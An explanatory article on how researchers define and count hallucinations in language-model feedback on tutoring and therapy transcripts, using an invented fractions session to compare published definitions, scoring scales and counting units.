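# Measuring Hallucination in AI Feedback on Human Transcripts

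## What counts as hallucination in feedback on a transcript?

In research on language models, hallucination means fluent output with no basis in the material the model worked from, or no basis in fact. It occurs in summaries, translations and answers to questions, and in the feedback a model writes from a transcript for the person who led a lesson, tutoring session or therapy session. For example, a tutor may read that she ignored a student's frustration when the student never showed any. Measuring how often this happens requires deciding which sentences to count, and the published definitions differ enough to change the result.

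### From recording to comment

Someone records a session, and speech-recognition software turns the recording into text. A language model receives the text and a rubric, the written criteria for grading the session. The model returns a score for each rubric item and a comment, usually several sentences long, that explains the score or suggests improvements.

In *Improving Assessment of Tutoring Practices using Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Han, Lin and colleagues (2024) had two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, assess the tutor in five transcripts of middle-school maths tutoring over Zoom. The models assessed five practices, including praising effort and reacting to errors. The simplest prompt told the model to return 1 if the tutor used a practice correctly and 0 if not, then briefly explain the score.

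Rubrics can be much coarser or much finer than that. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) prompts a model for a single rating of a classroom transcript, from 1 to 7, on one dimension of a standard observation scheme for teaching. In *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026) had their models answer 60 yes-or-no items for each hour-long therapy session. They then had a model write one sentence of praise, plus one concrete suggestion for each of the therapist's three weakest skill areas.

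Some of this feedback already reaches many people. *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (Demszky, Hicke and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,030 volunteer tutors who were preparing learners for the SAT, a US college admission test. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the suggestions from session transcripts, and separate software computed the accompanying statistics.

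### An invented session and comment

The tutoring excerpt and comment below are invented and short enough to check by eye. The excerpt's eight lines are all the model receives about the session.

| Line | Speaker | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tutor | What is three quarters plus one eighth? |
| 2 | Student | Four twelfths. I added the tops and I added the bottoms. |
| 3 | Tutor | Okay. Is four twelfths bigger or smaller than three quarters? |
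| 4 | Student | Smaller. Wait, that can't be right. |
| 5 | Tutor | Why can't it be right? |
| 6 | Student | Because I added something, so it should get bigger. |
| 7 | Tutor | Good, you caught that yourself. How many eighths are in three quarters? |
| 8 | Student | Six. So it's seven eighths. |

The rubric item comes from a study of human tutors, *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* (2026). A tutor scores 1 for responding to a maths error by asking the student to explain their thinking or to think again, and 0 for giving the answer or pointing out the error directly. Suppose the model returns a score of 1 and the following comment.

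| Sentence | Comment | Checked against the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The student first answered four twelfths. | Supported (line 2) |
| 2 | The tutor responded by asking whether four twelfths is bigger or smaller than three quarters. | Supported (line 3) |
| 3 | The student then realised that the answer could not be right. | Supported (line 4) |
| 4 | The tutor gave the correct answer, seven eighths, before the student found it. | Contradicted (the student gives it in line 8; the tutor never does) |
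| 5 | The student had made the same mistake in an earlier session. | Unsupported (no line bears on earlier sessions) |
| 6 | When a student makes a mistake, wait a few seconds before you speak. | General advice, with no claim about this session |

A claim is one statement in a comment that a rater can check against the transcript as the model received it. The comment therefore contains five claims, one in each of sentences 1 to 5.

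Sentence 4 is a contradicted claim, because the source shows it to be false. Sentence 5 is an unsupported claim, because the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Researchers call these intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, respectively. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, give the example of a news article that dates the US approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2021 contradicts the article, while one that adds a remark about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine includes something the article doesn't mention. That remark could still be true, and Ji and colleagues point out that an extrinsic hallucination is not always an error.

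### Faithful, factual and correct

If the student really had made the same mistake the week before, sentence 5 would be factual, meaning true of the world, but only by chance. It still would not be faithful, meaning supported by the source.

*On Assessing the Faithfulness of LLM-generated Feedback on Student Assignments* (Jia, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reports a case like this in feedback on written project reports. A model advised a student to show the code in a larger font. The font was small, but the model's input contained no information about font size. Jia and colleagues labelled the sentence an extrinsic hallucination.

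Feedback on a transcript can be right by luck, because a transcript omits much of the session. Pillai and colleagues note that their transcripts lost tone, pacing and emotional expression, and that removing identifying details sometimes removed names and places that mattered. A comment praising a therapist's gentle voice may be true even though nothing in such a transcript would support it.

A true sentence can contradict its source. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might count that reply as a hallucination, while one who tests knowledge of the world might not. A rater who has only the transcript of a session can judge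 feedback on it only by its faithfulness to the transcript.

Correctness is a separate criterion: an assessment is correct if it is right under the rubric. The assessment in the invented session is correct because the tutor asked the student to compare two fractions and then to explain, which earns a 1. Sentence 4 describes an event that didn't happen and would have called for a 0, so the comment conflicts with its own correct score.

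The usual test of correctness, which compares the model's scores with human scores, would not catch the invented output. In *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors*, for example, human raters scored the transcripts and reconciled their disagreements, and the researchers compared the result with scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model. The opposite failure is also possible, since sentences 1 to 3 under a score of 0 would be a wholly faithful comment attached to a wrong assessment. Han and colleagues had their coder mark correctness and hallucination separately, and they treated output as desirable only when it passed on both.

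### Reports, judgements and advice

Feedback comments mix reports of what happened, judgements of quality and advice. Only the reports can be checked directly against the transcript. A rater does this by finding a line that confirms or contradicts the report, or by establishing that no such line exists.

A rater cannot check a judgement such as "the tutor handled the error well" against a single line of the transcript. The rater needs both the events and the rubric to decide whether the judgement is correct. Two raters could agree on every word of the transcript and still disagree about whether the tutor handled the error well.

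Advice is neither true nor false. Sentence 6 may be wise or useless, but nothing the tutor did could contradict it. Advice can also have little connection to the session. In the trial by Demszky and colleagues, three of the 17 tutors interviewed said that after reading their feedback they started asking "what questions do you have?" instead of "any questions?". The researchers had written that substitution into the prompt. It may have been excellent advice for all three, but a tutor who never said "any questions?" could have received it too.

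Advice often implies a factual claim, though, and a rater can check that claim. In feedback on one of the project reports, a model suggested a clearer structure, "such as a table of contents". The report already had one, and Jia and colleagues labelled the suggestion an intrinsic hallucination. Similarly, advising a tutor "next time, let the student find the answer" would imply the false event in sentence 4 without stating it.

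Reports can also imply events that never happened. In the study by Han and colleagues, GPT-3.5 wrote that one tutor had not responded to negative self-talk by validating the student's feelings. This was literally true, but the student had not engaged in any negative self-talk, and the coder marked the comment as a hallucination for implying otherwise.

The rubric may be partly at fault. If a prompt allows only 1 for correct use and 0 for incorrect use, there is no score for an occasion that never arose. The therapy scale that Pillai and colleagues used includes a separate code for an action that the therapist appropriately left out.

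A rater who checks only the explicit claims in a sentence will find fewer hallucinations than one who also checks its unstated assumptions. Liu and colleagues let whoever builds the evaluation decide how to extract claims from the text, and ask only that the choice be open to inspection.

### How the definitions differ

Liu and colleagues also supply a formula that makes the competing definitions easy to compare. They break an output *y* into its set of claims, *C(y)*. Each claim *c* gets one of three values (true, false or unknown) by comparison with a stated reference, under a stated policy for settling conflicts between sources. With *x* for the input and *T* for the function that assigns the values, the output hallucinates if and only if

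*T(x, c)* = false for at least one claim *c* in *C(y)*.

For transcript feedback, the reference is the transcript, and the policy is that it takes precedence over everything else. Unknown claims do not count as hallucinations under this rule, so a comment consisting only of sentence 5 would contain no hallucinations.

Jia and colleagues define hallucination differently. They count feedback as hallucinated if it contradicts the student's work (false) or cannot be verified from that work (unknown).

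Coscia, Duwal and colleagues (2026) define hallucination in yet another way in *Calibrating Trustworthiness*. They built a tool to evaluate a model that advises learners on their summaries of a digital textbook, so their source is a textbook passage rather than a transcript. A second model judges whether the passage entails a claim, contradicts it or is neutral toward it. A claim is labeled "hallucination" if the passage is neutral toward it, and "misinformation" if the passage contradicts it or the claim is subjective. Applied to tutoring, this scheme would give the harsh label "misinformation" to an opinion such as "the tutor handled the error well".

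One definition of hallucination counts false claims, another counts claims whose truth is unknown, and a third counts both. The choice of definition can change which system appears to hallucinate more. Of the two feedback systems that Jia and colleagues tested, one had more contradicted content than the other (16.0% against 9.8%) but less unsupported content (11.1% against 13.7%).

Other definitions cover more than false and unknown claims. Han and colleagues include fabricated facts, illogical statements and irrelevant responses. They cite the survey by Ji and colleagues, whose general definition of hallucination is content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". That definition does not mention irrelevance. The closest mention in the survey's general discussion is that translation researchers use "hallucination" for output completely disconnected from the original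 text.

Yu and Evans's *Ten Criteria for Evaluating the Quality, Relevance and Usability of Generative AI* is a checklist for schools from the Center for Assessment, a US organisation that works on educational testing. Its description of hallucination is about as broad, covering information that is factually incorrect, irrelevant or unverifiable. The checklist also tells teachers to ask whether the feedback "matches what the student actually did", a fair plain-English test of faithfulness.

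Applied to the last three sentences of the invented comment, with the transcript as the source throughout, the definitions give these labels:

| Definition | Sentence 4: tutor gave the answer | Sentence 5: same mistake in an earlier session | Sentence 6: wait before you speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination only if the rater finds it irrelevant |
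| Jia and colleagues | Intrinsic hallucination | Extrinsic hallucination | Extrinsic hallucination if the rater finds it irrelevant |
| Coscia and colleagues | Misinformation | Hallucination | Depends on whether the tool extracts a claim |
| Liu and colleagues | Hallucination | Unknown, not counted | No claim, not counted |
| Yu and Evans | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination only if the rater finds it irrelevant |

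Sentence 4 is the most clearly false in the comment, but it is the one that Coscia and colleagues would not call a hallucination. Sentence 5 counts as a hallucination for everyone except Liu and colleagues.

The advice in sentence 6 is the hardest to classify. Jia and colleagues' formal definition does not mention relevance, yet they list a suggestion to add examples or mock-ups as an extrinsic hallucination, explaining that the text is irrelevant. Coscia and colleagues have a measure called Alignment for claims that relate to nothing in the passage, the learner's summary or the conversation, such as a study tip that "may be sound". Under their rules, the same tip would also be a hallucination because the passage neither supports nor contradicts it.

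Some papers keep the same rule but compare the feedback with a different source. *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (Zhao, Silva and Poulsen, 2025), which is about grading short answers, counts output that is inconsistent with the grading criteria, such as an invented rubric item, as hallucination. Under that definition, a comment that faults a tutor for skipping a greeting could be faithful to the transcript and still be a hallucination if the rubric has no item on greetings. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) distinguishes between feedback that conflicts with the student's work, with itself, and with the facts of the subject. In *Be My Tutor* (2026), where language models critique each other's answers, "feedback hallucination" means feedback disconnected from the problem at hand, whether or not anything in it is false.

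Argument cannot settle which of these should be called hallucination. If a study reports contradicted and unsupported claims as separate counts, readers can work out the rate under any of the three narrower definitions, which they can't do from a single figure for "hallucination". Liu and colleagues ask evaluators to state the reference, what the model could see of it and how they resolve conflicts between sources. For feedback on a session, that means stating which version of the transcript the model received, whether raters could also hear the recording, and how they treated advice.

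## How does the none, partial and full scale for tutor feedback work?

Han and colleagues give each comment one hallucination code instead of judging its claims one by one. A coder compares the comment with the transcript and marks it "none" if it contains no hallucination, "partial" if it contains some, and "full" if it is entirely hallucinated. The coder then gives the comment a second code for correctness. The scale is simple enough to use on any comment, but the study behind it is small, and the group's later transcript studies did not use it.

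### The two codes

Each comment covers one principle of good tutoring, such as praising effort, in one transcript. The codes have these meanings:

| Code | Hallucination | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | The model generated nothing for this principle | The model generated nothing for this principle |
| 0 | No hallucination | Incorrect assessment |
| 0.5 | Hallucinated and faithful content together | Not used |
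| 1 | Wholly hallucinated comment | Correct assessment |

The numbers run in opposite directions, since 1 is the worst hallucination code and the best correctness code. A −1 marks a gap rather than a low score, so anyone averaging the codes has to remove it first. The comments that do exist fall into six cells:

| | Correct assessment (1) | Incorrect assessment (0) |
|---|---|---|
| No hallucination (0) | The comment is faithful and the assessment is right | The reported events happened, but the model misapplied the rubric |
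| Partial hallucination (0.5) | The assessment is right, but the comment mixes real and invented support for it | The assessment is wrong and some of the comment is invented |
| Full hallucination (1) | The assessment is right, but nothing in the comment justifies it | The assessment is wrong and so is the whole comment |

Han and colleagues want a model's feedback to fall only in the top left cell. With a score of 0, sentences 1 to 3 of the invented comment would fall in the top right cell. They would pass any fact-check, and only someone who knows the rubric would notice the mistake.

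In the bottom left cell, a model might give the tutor a score of 1, which the tutor deserves, but justify it by citing a conversation that never took place. A tutor who read that comment would probably stop trusting the feedback.

The boundary between the columns is less clear than it looks in the grid, because the coder judged correctness by checking the feedback and the score together against the transcript. If the score is right but the reasons are invented, coders might disagree about whether the assessment is correct. If such assessments were counted as incorrect, the bottom left cell would be nearly empty.

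A vague comment can also reach the best cell. "The tutor reacted well to the error" contains almost nothing that could be false, so with a score of 1 it would count as faithful and correct, even though the tutor would learn very little from it.

### Coding the invented comment

The invented comment on the fractions session gets 1 for correctness and 0.5 for hallucination, because sentences 1 to 3 are faithful and sentences 4 and 5 are not.

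Deleting sentence 5 would leave the hallucination code at 0.5, because sentence 4 would remain. Deleting both would lower it to 0. If only sentences 4 and 5 remained, the code would be 1. If the general advice in sentence 6 also remained, a coder who counts advice as faithful content would give 0.5, and one who ignores advice would give 1.

A comment with one hallucinated claim out of eleven gets the same 0.5 as a comment with ten, so 0.5 does not mean that half of the comment is hallucinated. The code also does not distinguish claims that contradict the transcript from claims that merely lack support in it.

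Correctness is easy to code here because the rubric item allows only 0 or 1. Three of the four prompts in the study asked for a score from 0 to 5, with one point for each criterion the tutor met. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Tutors' Performance in Reacting to Students* (Kakarla, Thomas and colleagues, 2024), a companion study by the same group, lists five criteria for reacting to an error. The tutor should acknowledge the student's effort, encourage the student to find the mistake, avoid naming the error directly, stay on the problem at hand, and be accurate and sincere.

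The tutor in the invented session meets four of these fairly clearly. Whether "Good, you caught that yourself" acknowledges effort is debatable, so the right score could be 4 or 5. Han and colleagues do not say how close a score out of five had to be for their coder to call it correct.

### The transcripts and the prompts

The tutoring sessions lasted about 30 minutes. Each student worked alone in a Zoom breakout room, while a tutor moved among three to five rooms and gave one-to-one help. Han and colleagues transcribed the recordings with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition software, and picked five transcripts at random. Han and colleagues describe a maths tutor teaching five students basic arithmetic, which suggests that all five transcripts show the same tutor.

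The models had to judge the tutor's social and emotional support for the student, not the maths teaching. The researchers chose five principles from earlier work on tutor training:

- **Giving effective praise:** praise the student's effort, not a right answer or a good grade. "You are so smart" is an example of what to avoid.
- **Supporting a growth mindset:** encourage the process of learning, not just getting the answer.
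- **Reacting to errors:** guide students to notice and correct a mistake themselves, without pointing straight at it.
- **Responding to negative self-talk:** when a student says something like "I can't do this", acknowledge the feeling and build the student's confidence.
- **Using motivational strategies:** reward hard work, for example with time at the end of the session to talk about the student's interests.

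None of the four prompts told the model what to do if the student made no errors or never engaged in negative self-talk.

Two of the prompts were "zero-shot", meaning they contained no worked examples. Tree of Thoughts, a technique that organises a task into branches, here took the form of three layers of questions. The fourth prompt used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software selects passages for the model.

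| Prompt | What the model had to write | Score requested |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot I | A brief explanation of the score | 0 or 1 |
| Zero-shot II | Any incorrect use of the principle, with evidence and the criteria not met; otherwise the criteria met, with evidence | 0 to 5 |
| Tree of Thoughts | Which criteria the tutor met and missed, then evidence for a second score | 0 to 5, then 0 or 1 |
| RAG | The tutor's own sentences as evidence of correct and incorrect use, sorted by criterion | 0 to 5 |

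Zero-shot I lets the model explain freely, while the RAG prompt mostly calls for sentences copied from the transcript, which gives the model fewer chances to invent something. A better hallucination code for RAG could therefore reflect the form of the answer as much as the retrieval.

### How retrieval changes what the model sees

With the zero-shot and Tree of Thoughts prompts, the model received the transcript and had to find the relevant moments itself. With RAG, software first converted the transcript and the principles into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. For each assessment, the software searched this database of embeddings for material related to the principle and passed that material to the model.

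The selection can help by removing long stretches of talk unrelated to the principle, but it can also remove something the model needs. In the invented session, a search for "reacting to errors" might return lines 2 to 4, where the student gives the wrong answer and begins to doubt it, but miss line 8, where the student reaches seven eighths. The model might then write that the student never found the answer.

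Lines 2 to 4 alone don't support that claim, and the whole transcript contradicts it. Han and colleagues had their coder use the actual transcript, which is sensible if the aim is to protect the tutor from false feedback. A hallucination code for RAG can therefore mean either that the model invented something or that the search missed the line that would have corrected it.

This problem especially affects claims that something never happened. A few retrieved passages can show that a tutor praised effort, but not that the tutor never did so in half an hour. The RAG prompt also called for the tutor's sentences as evidence, although judging whether the tutor reacted well often depends on the student's words. Han and colleagues do not report how long the passages were or how many the model received, so readers cannot tell how much of each session it received.

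### The results and how far they go

GPT-3.5 produced faithful comments with correct assessments only with the RAG prompt. Its hallucinations under the other three prompts included the remark about negative self-talk that never occurred. GPT-4 did better overall, and its results were more accurate with RAG and Zero-shot I than with the other two prompts. Han and colleagues concluded that RAG was the strategy that worked consistently across both models.

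The GPT-4 result weakens the case for retrieval, because Zero-shot I also did well, though it was the plainest prompt in the study and gave the model the whole transcript. Retrieval may have helped GPT-3.5 with long transcripts that GPT-4 could handle without it. We can't tell from this study, because the RAG prompt changed what the model saw, what it had to write and, compared with Zero-shot I, how it had to score. A fair test would keep the instructions the same and change only the passages. Pillai and colleagues later compared therapy feedback with and without retrieval and found no preference for either, but their system retrieved from a therapy manual rather than the session.

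Han and colleagues chart the hallucination and correctness results but give no counts in the text. With five transcripts and five principles, each combination of model and prompt can produce at most 25 comments, for a maximum of 200 across all combinations. In a full set of 25, each comment accounts for four percentage points.

Suppose one prompt gave the desired result in 20 of 25 cases and another in 15. The 95% confidence intervals would be about 61% to 91% and 41% to 77%, so the 20-point gap could easily be due to chance. Even a prompt with no hallucinations in 25 comments could have a true rate as high as 11%. These calculations treat the comments as independent, which likely understates the uncertainty because the comments concern the same five sessions and probably the same tutor.

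One person did all the coding, which Han and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They call the study preliminary and say they plan to use several coders later. They don't report hiding from the coder which prompt produced each output, and the outputs looked different enough for the coder to tell. A coder who expected RAG to do well might have judged its borderline comments more leniently.

Some of the same researchers have since taken a stricter view of coding. In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) argue that disagreement between raters can reveal where a category is badly defined, and they want studies to report who the raters were and how they developed the coding rules. They cite a review of research on AI in higher education in which 51.5% of the articles gave no reliability measures or coding protocols. With a single coder, there is no disagreement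 to examine, so nobody knows, for example, whether a second person would have separated 0 from 0.5 in the same way.

The cost figures are more precise, because the researchers calculated them from the length of each input and output and OpenAI's prices at the time:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo, cost per evaluation | GPT-4 Turbo, cost per evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot I | $0.100 | $1.035 |
| Zero-shot II | $0.014 | $0.188 |
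| Tree of Thoughts | $0.013 | $0.137 |
| RAG | $0.008 | $0.137 |

Han and colleagues write in the abstract of the published version that RAG had "the lowest financial costs". That is true for GPT-3.5, but with GPT-4 RAG tied with Tree of Thoughts. Zero-shot I, the other prompt that did well with GPT-4, cost more than seven times as much as RAG.

OpenAI has since replaced both models with much stronger ones, so the ranking of the prompts and the prices are too dated to guide a choice today. The two codes don't depend on the model and could be applied to current systems unchanged.

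### What the group did next

Han and colleagues planned to build a system that would recommend training lessons based on the model's assessments. In such a system, a comment about an event that never happened could send a tutor to a lesson for no reason. In their other transcript studies, the group partly address this problem by checking whether the relevant event happened, but they do not score the written comments for hallucination.

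Kakarla and colleagues saw this problem when they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on real tutoring dialogues, 50 in all. GPT-3.5 correctly recognised only 54% of the dialogues without a student error, and GPT-4 recognised 63%. Asked to point to one of the supposed errors, GPT-4 replied that it was "not explicitly mentioned" but could be inferred from the student's uncertainty. A comment about how the tutor handled such an error would score at least 0.5 on the hallucination scale.

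In the companion study, Kakarla and colleagues instead scored the models' assessments of tutors only where the model and a human agreed that the student had made an error. That left 17 dialogues for GPT-3.5 and 23 for GPT-4. The scores measure how well the models judged a tutor's response to a real error, but leave out dialogues in which a model imagined one. The researchers suggested checking for an error first in future.

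Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025) built that check into their method in *Leveraging LLMs to Assess Tutor Moves in Real-Life Dialogues*. They used 50 transcripts of remote maths tutoring and five models: three versions of GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and LearnLM, a Google model adapted for education. Each model first answered a "filter" question about whether the tutor had praised the student or the student had made an error. The model judged how well the tutor had acted only if the answer was yes.

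Two researchers who answered the same questions agreed on 96% of the filter answers for both skills, but on only 78% of the judgements about praise and 72% of those about errors. The models matched the human answer to the filter question in 94% to 98% of transcripts for praise and 82% to 88% for errors. A filter therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since in 6 of the 50 transcripts even the best model disagreed with the humans about whether there was an error.

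The reported scores for judging quality were 83% to 89% for praise and 73% to 77% for errors, but the scoring method inflated them. Thomas and colleagues gave a model two points for matching the human on both questions and one for matching only on whether the situation had arisen. They also gave two points when both agreed that it had not arisen, even though there was then no quality to judge.

The human coders found praise in 22 of the 50 transcripts (44%). A model that got every filter question right and every judgement of praise wrong would earn two points for each of the other 28 transcripts and one for each of these 22, a total of 78 out of 100. The same calculation for errors gives 75. If the published percentages are totals of this kind, as they appear to be, they are a poor measure of how well the models judged tutors.

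This study also used the code −1, but to mean that the filter condition was not met. Gu, Zhao and colleagues used −1 in a similar way in *Toward Automated Qualitative Analysis*. In nine transcripts of online English lessons, their annotators marked each use of a tutoring strategy as not applicable (−1), undesired (0) or desired (1). A reader who knows the scale from Han and colleagues could easily mistake these for correctness codes, but they describe the tutor rather than the model's output.

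GPT-3.5 did badly on that task. It found 33% to 43% of the correct labels, depending on the strategy, and ruled out wrong ones 66% to 74% of the time. Random guessing among three labels would achieve about 33% and 67%.

The group has also studied feedback on tutors' written answers in training lessons, where there is no session transcript to check. In *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2025), tutors could rate comments from GPT-3.5 as helpful, not helpful or incorrect. A tutor could mark a comment "incorrect" because it made a false statement about the answer, gave bad advice or assessed the answer wrongly, so these ratings can't replace a hallucination code.

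The most recent transcript study, *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors*, keeps the two-step method and applies it to six tutoring skills. Gemini 2.5 Pro first labels whether the tutor had an opportunity to use a skill. If so, it returns a score of 0 or 1 with short evidence from the transcript. The researchers checked these labels and scores against human judgements on ten transcripts, but they did not report whether the evidence was faithful.

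## How should a partly hallucinated comment be counted?

The best record of a partly hallucinated comment is a list of its claims, with a judgement on each. Readers can compute a summary score from this list, but they can't recover the list from a score such as the 0.5 that Han and colleagues gave to mixed comments. The summary also depends heavily on the scoring rule. Under published rules, the invented comment on the fractions session could be labelled either "hallucinated" or "no hallucination".

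### Four meanings of a middle grade

The 0.5 code is meant for mixed comments, but a rater with only three codes to choose from may also use it for a claim that is half right, for a trivial slip, or for a case that is hard to decide. The fractions session can supply an example of each:

| Meaning of the 0.5 | Example | Checked against the transcript | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed comment | The student first answered four twelfths. The tutor then gave the right answer. | True (line 2), then false (line 8) | Delete the false sentence |
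| Partly supported claim | The tutor had the student compare two fractions on a number line. | The comparison is in line 3, but no line mentions a number line | Rewrite the claim |
| Minor error | The tutor asked three questions. | The tutor asked four (lines 1, 3, 5 and 7) | Correct the number, or let it stand |
| Rater's doubt | The tutor praised the student's effort. | "Good, you caught that yourself" (line 7) may or may not be praise for effort | Ask a second rater, or clarify the rubric |

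Whether a rater sees a mixed comment or a partly supported claim depends on how finely they divide the text. If the rater splits the number-line sentence in two, it becomes a supported claim about a comparison and an unsupported claim about a number line. A rater who keeps it whole needs a grade for partial support, which counts as a pass in a lenient rate but not in a strict one.

Whether an error is minor depends on its consequences and has little to do with how much of the comment is supported. "The tutor asked three questions" is plainly false but would not mislead anyone about anything important. "The tutor listened to the student's answer and laughed at it" is half supported, but the unsupported half could get the tutor fired. A rater who was thinking "not entirely right" might give both comments 0.5.

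When a rater gives "praised the student's effort" a 0.5 out of doubt, the score reflects the rater's uncertainty. A second rater, or a sentence added to the rubric, might change the score to 0 or 1 even though the comment stays the same.

Some scoring rules don't count an answer as a hallucination if the model itself expresses uncertainty. In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) tested 17 language models on 827 questions in Arabic. Their annotators labelled an answer "no hallucination" if the model answered cautiously or admitted that it didn't know. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition that uses the same data, similarly counts a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty as an error but not a hallucination.

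Leaving hedged claims out of the count makes sense for quiz questions, where the alternative to hedging is a confident guess. It is too generous for feedback on a transcript. "The tutor may have given the answer away" would not be counted, even though the transcript shows that she didn't. The model had the whole transcript, so it didn't need to guess, and the tutor would still read the sentence as a criticism.

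Researchers who want to know about support, seriousness and the rater's confidence have to record them in separate columns, because a single code can't represent all three.

### The same comment in different units

In the invented comment, sentences 4 and 5 are hallucinated and sentence 6 is general advice. The score depends on what the rater counts:

| What the rater counts | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole comment, on the three-grade scale | 0.5 |
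| The whole comment, yes or no | Hallucinated |
| Sentences | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Checkable claims | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Checkable claims, contradicted ones only | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Words in hallucinated sentences | 24 of 69 (35%) |

The sentence-level rate (33%) is lower than the claim-level rate (40%) because sentence 6 contains no checkable claim. If the model added four more sentences of general advice, the sentence-level rate would fall to 20% (2 in 10), while the claim-level rate would stay at 40%.

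Even when claims are counted, a model can lower its hallucination rate by adding accurate summary. Suppose the model instead opened with six true sentences about what happened in the session, each containing one claim. The rate would fall to 2 in 12 sentences (17%) or 2 in 11 claims (18%). The tutor would read the same two hallucinated statements, plus six things she already knew. The count of hallucinated claims per comment would still be 2, which is a good reason to report it next to the rate.

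Claims are also harder to count than sentences. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, built a scheme for grading faithfulness at the travel company Expedia, partly for summaries of customer-support conversations. They found it hard to justify any particular number of facts in a summary, because "the boundary between different 'pieces of facts' can be fuzzy", so they counted altered sentences instead.

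Sentence 4 of the invented comment is partly true: "The tutor gave the correct answer, seven eighths, before the student found it." One rater might count it as a single false claim. Another might count "the correct answer is seven eighths" as a separate, true claim. The comment would then have two hallucinated claims out of six instead of two out of five, and its rate would drop from 40% to 33% without any change to the text. Raters need a rule for splitting sentences before they start, and a comparison between two systems is only fair if the same rule applies to both.

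Counting by sentence also has a drawback, because many sentences make little sense alone. For example, a rater can't tell what "the same mistake" in sentence 5 refers to without reading sentence 1. When Jing and colleagues had GPT-4 grade 1,393 accurate sentences one at a time, it gave 6.8% of them the worst possible score, mostly because a single sentence left out so much. In one case it marked down "no further assistance was requested" for failing to capture the essence of the conversation. Raters who work sentence by sentence need instructions to ignore this kind of incompleteness.

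### What averages hide

Suppose one system writes ten comments that each score 0.5, while another writes five that score 0 and five that score 1. Both average 0.5, but everyone who uses the first system gets a mix of true and hallucinated content. With the second, half the users get a sound comment and half get one that is entirely hallucinated.

It isn't obvious whether a partly hallucinated comment is better or worse than a wholly invented one. A wholly invented comment might look as if it belonged to someone else's session, and the tutor would then probably discard it. One false claim among several true ones is easier to miss.

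The average also assumes that a partial hallucination is exactly half as bad as a full one. If partial hallucinations counted as 0.3, the first system would score better than the second, at 0.3 against 0.5, but if they counted as 0.7, it would score worse. The coding rules give no reason to prefer 0.5 to either number. A study can avoid the problem by reporting how many comments fell into each category.

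Averaging goes badly wrong if the −1s for missing comments stay in, because lower is better on the hallucination scale. Here are three imaginary models, each asked for ten comments:

| Model | Faithful (0) | Wholly hallucinated (1) | Nothing generated (−1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 5 | −0.5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 | −0.1 |

Model A finishes last even though it did everything right. Model C ranks above it despite inventing half of the comments it wrote, because the −1 for each of its four silences more than offsets its three inventions. On the correctness scale, where higher is better, the same −1 would rank silence below a wrong assessment.

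Leaving out the −1s corrects the average but rewards a model for skipping difficult cases. Model B would then tie with model A at 0, despite writing half as many comments. Readers also need the number of missing comments.

Length distorts any yes-or-no rule. If each sentence has a chance *p* of containing an error, independently of the others, a comment of *n* sentences contains at least one error with probability

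1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 5%, the results are:

| Sentences in the comment | Chance of at least one error | Expected number of sentences with errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |

A model that writes twenty sentences will look almost three times as bad as one that writes five, even though their sentences are equally reliable. The difference is real for the tutor, since the longer comment contains more errors on average. But a developer who wants to know whether a new model hallucinates less would mostly be measuring length.

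A weakness of the three-grade scale is that scores depend on comment length. A comment with only one claim can't mix hallucinated and faithful content, so it can only score 0 or 1. A long comment will almost never score 1. At a 5% error rate, the chance that all five sentences of a comment are wrong is about 3 in 10 million. Longer comments therefore tend to score 0.5 regardless of the model's quality.

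Real errors are not independent, because a model that hallucinates an argument between tutor and student may write three sentences about it. This clustering means that more comments are free of errors than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where every comment is either all wrong or all right, only 5% of comments would contain an error, regardless of length.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 450 clinical notes, almost all written by GPT-4, against transcripts of primary-care consultations. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination.

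Even at that low rate, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one error if the errors were independent, because the notes averaged 29 sentences each. The share would be lower if the errors clustered. It can't be above 42%, because the 191 sentences with errors can't fall in more than 191 notes. A doctor deciding whether to read every note before signing it needs the figure per note.

The 1.47% rate also pools 18 different experiments, most of which tried out a new prompt or workflow. In one, GPT-4 first broke the transcript into short facts and then wrote the note from those. That experiment alone produced 54 of the 191 hallucinated sentences, from 25 of the 450 notes. The overall rate therefore depends on which ideas the researchers tried, and it doesn't describe any system someone would use.

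### How other scales treat partial errors

Alansari and Luqman's annotators label a response "no hallucination" if its main answer is right, even if the model has added a false detail, and record the false words separately. If the assessment counts as the main answer in feedback, annotators following this rule would label the invented comment "no hallucination" because its assessment was correct. They would list sentences 4 and 5 as false or unsupported text.

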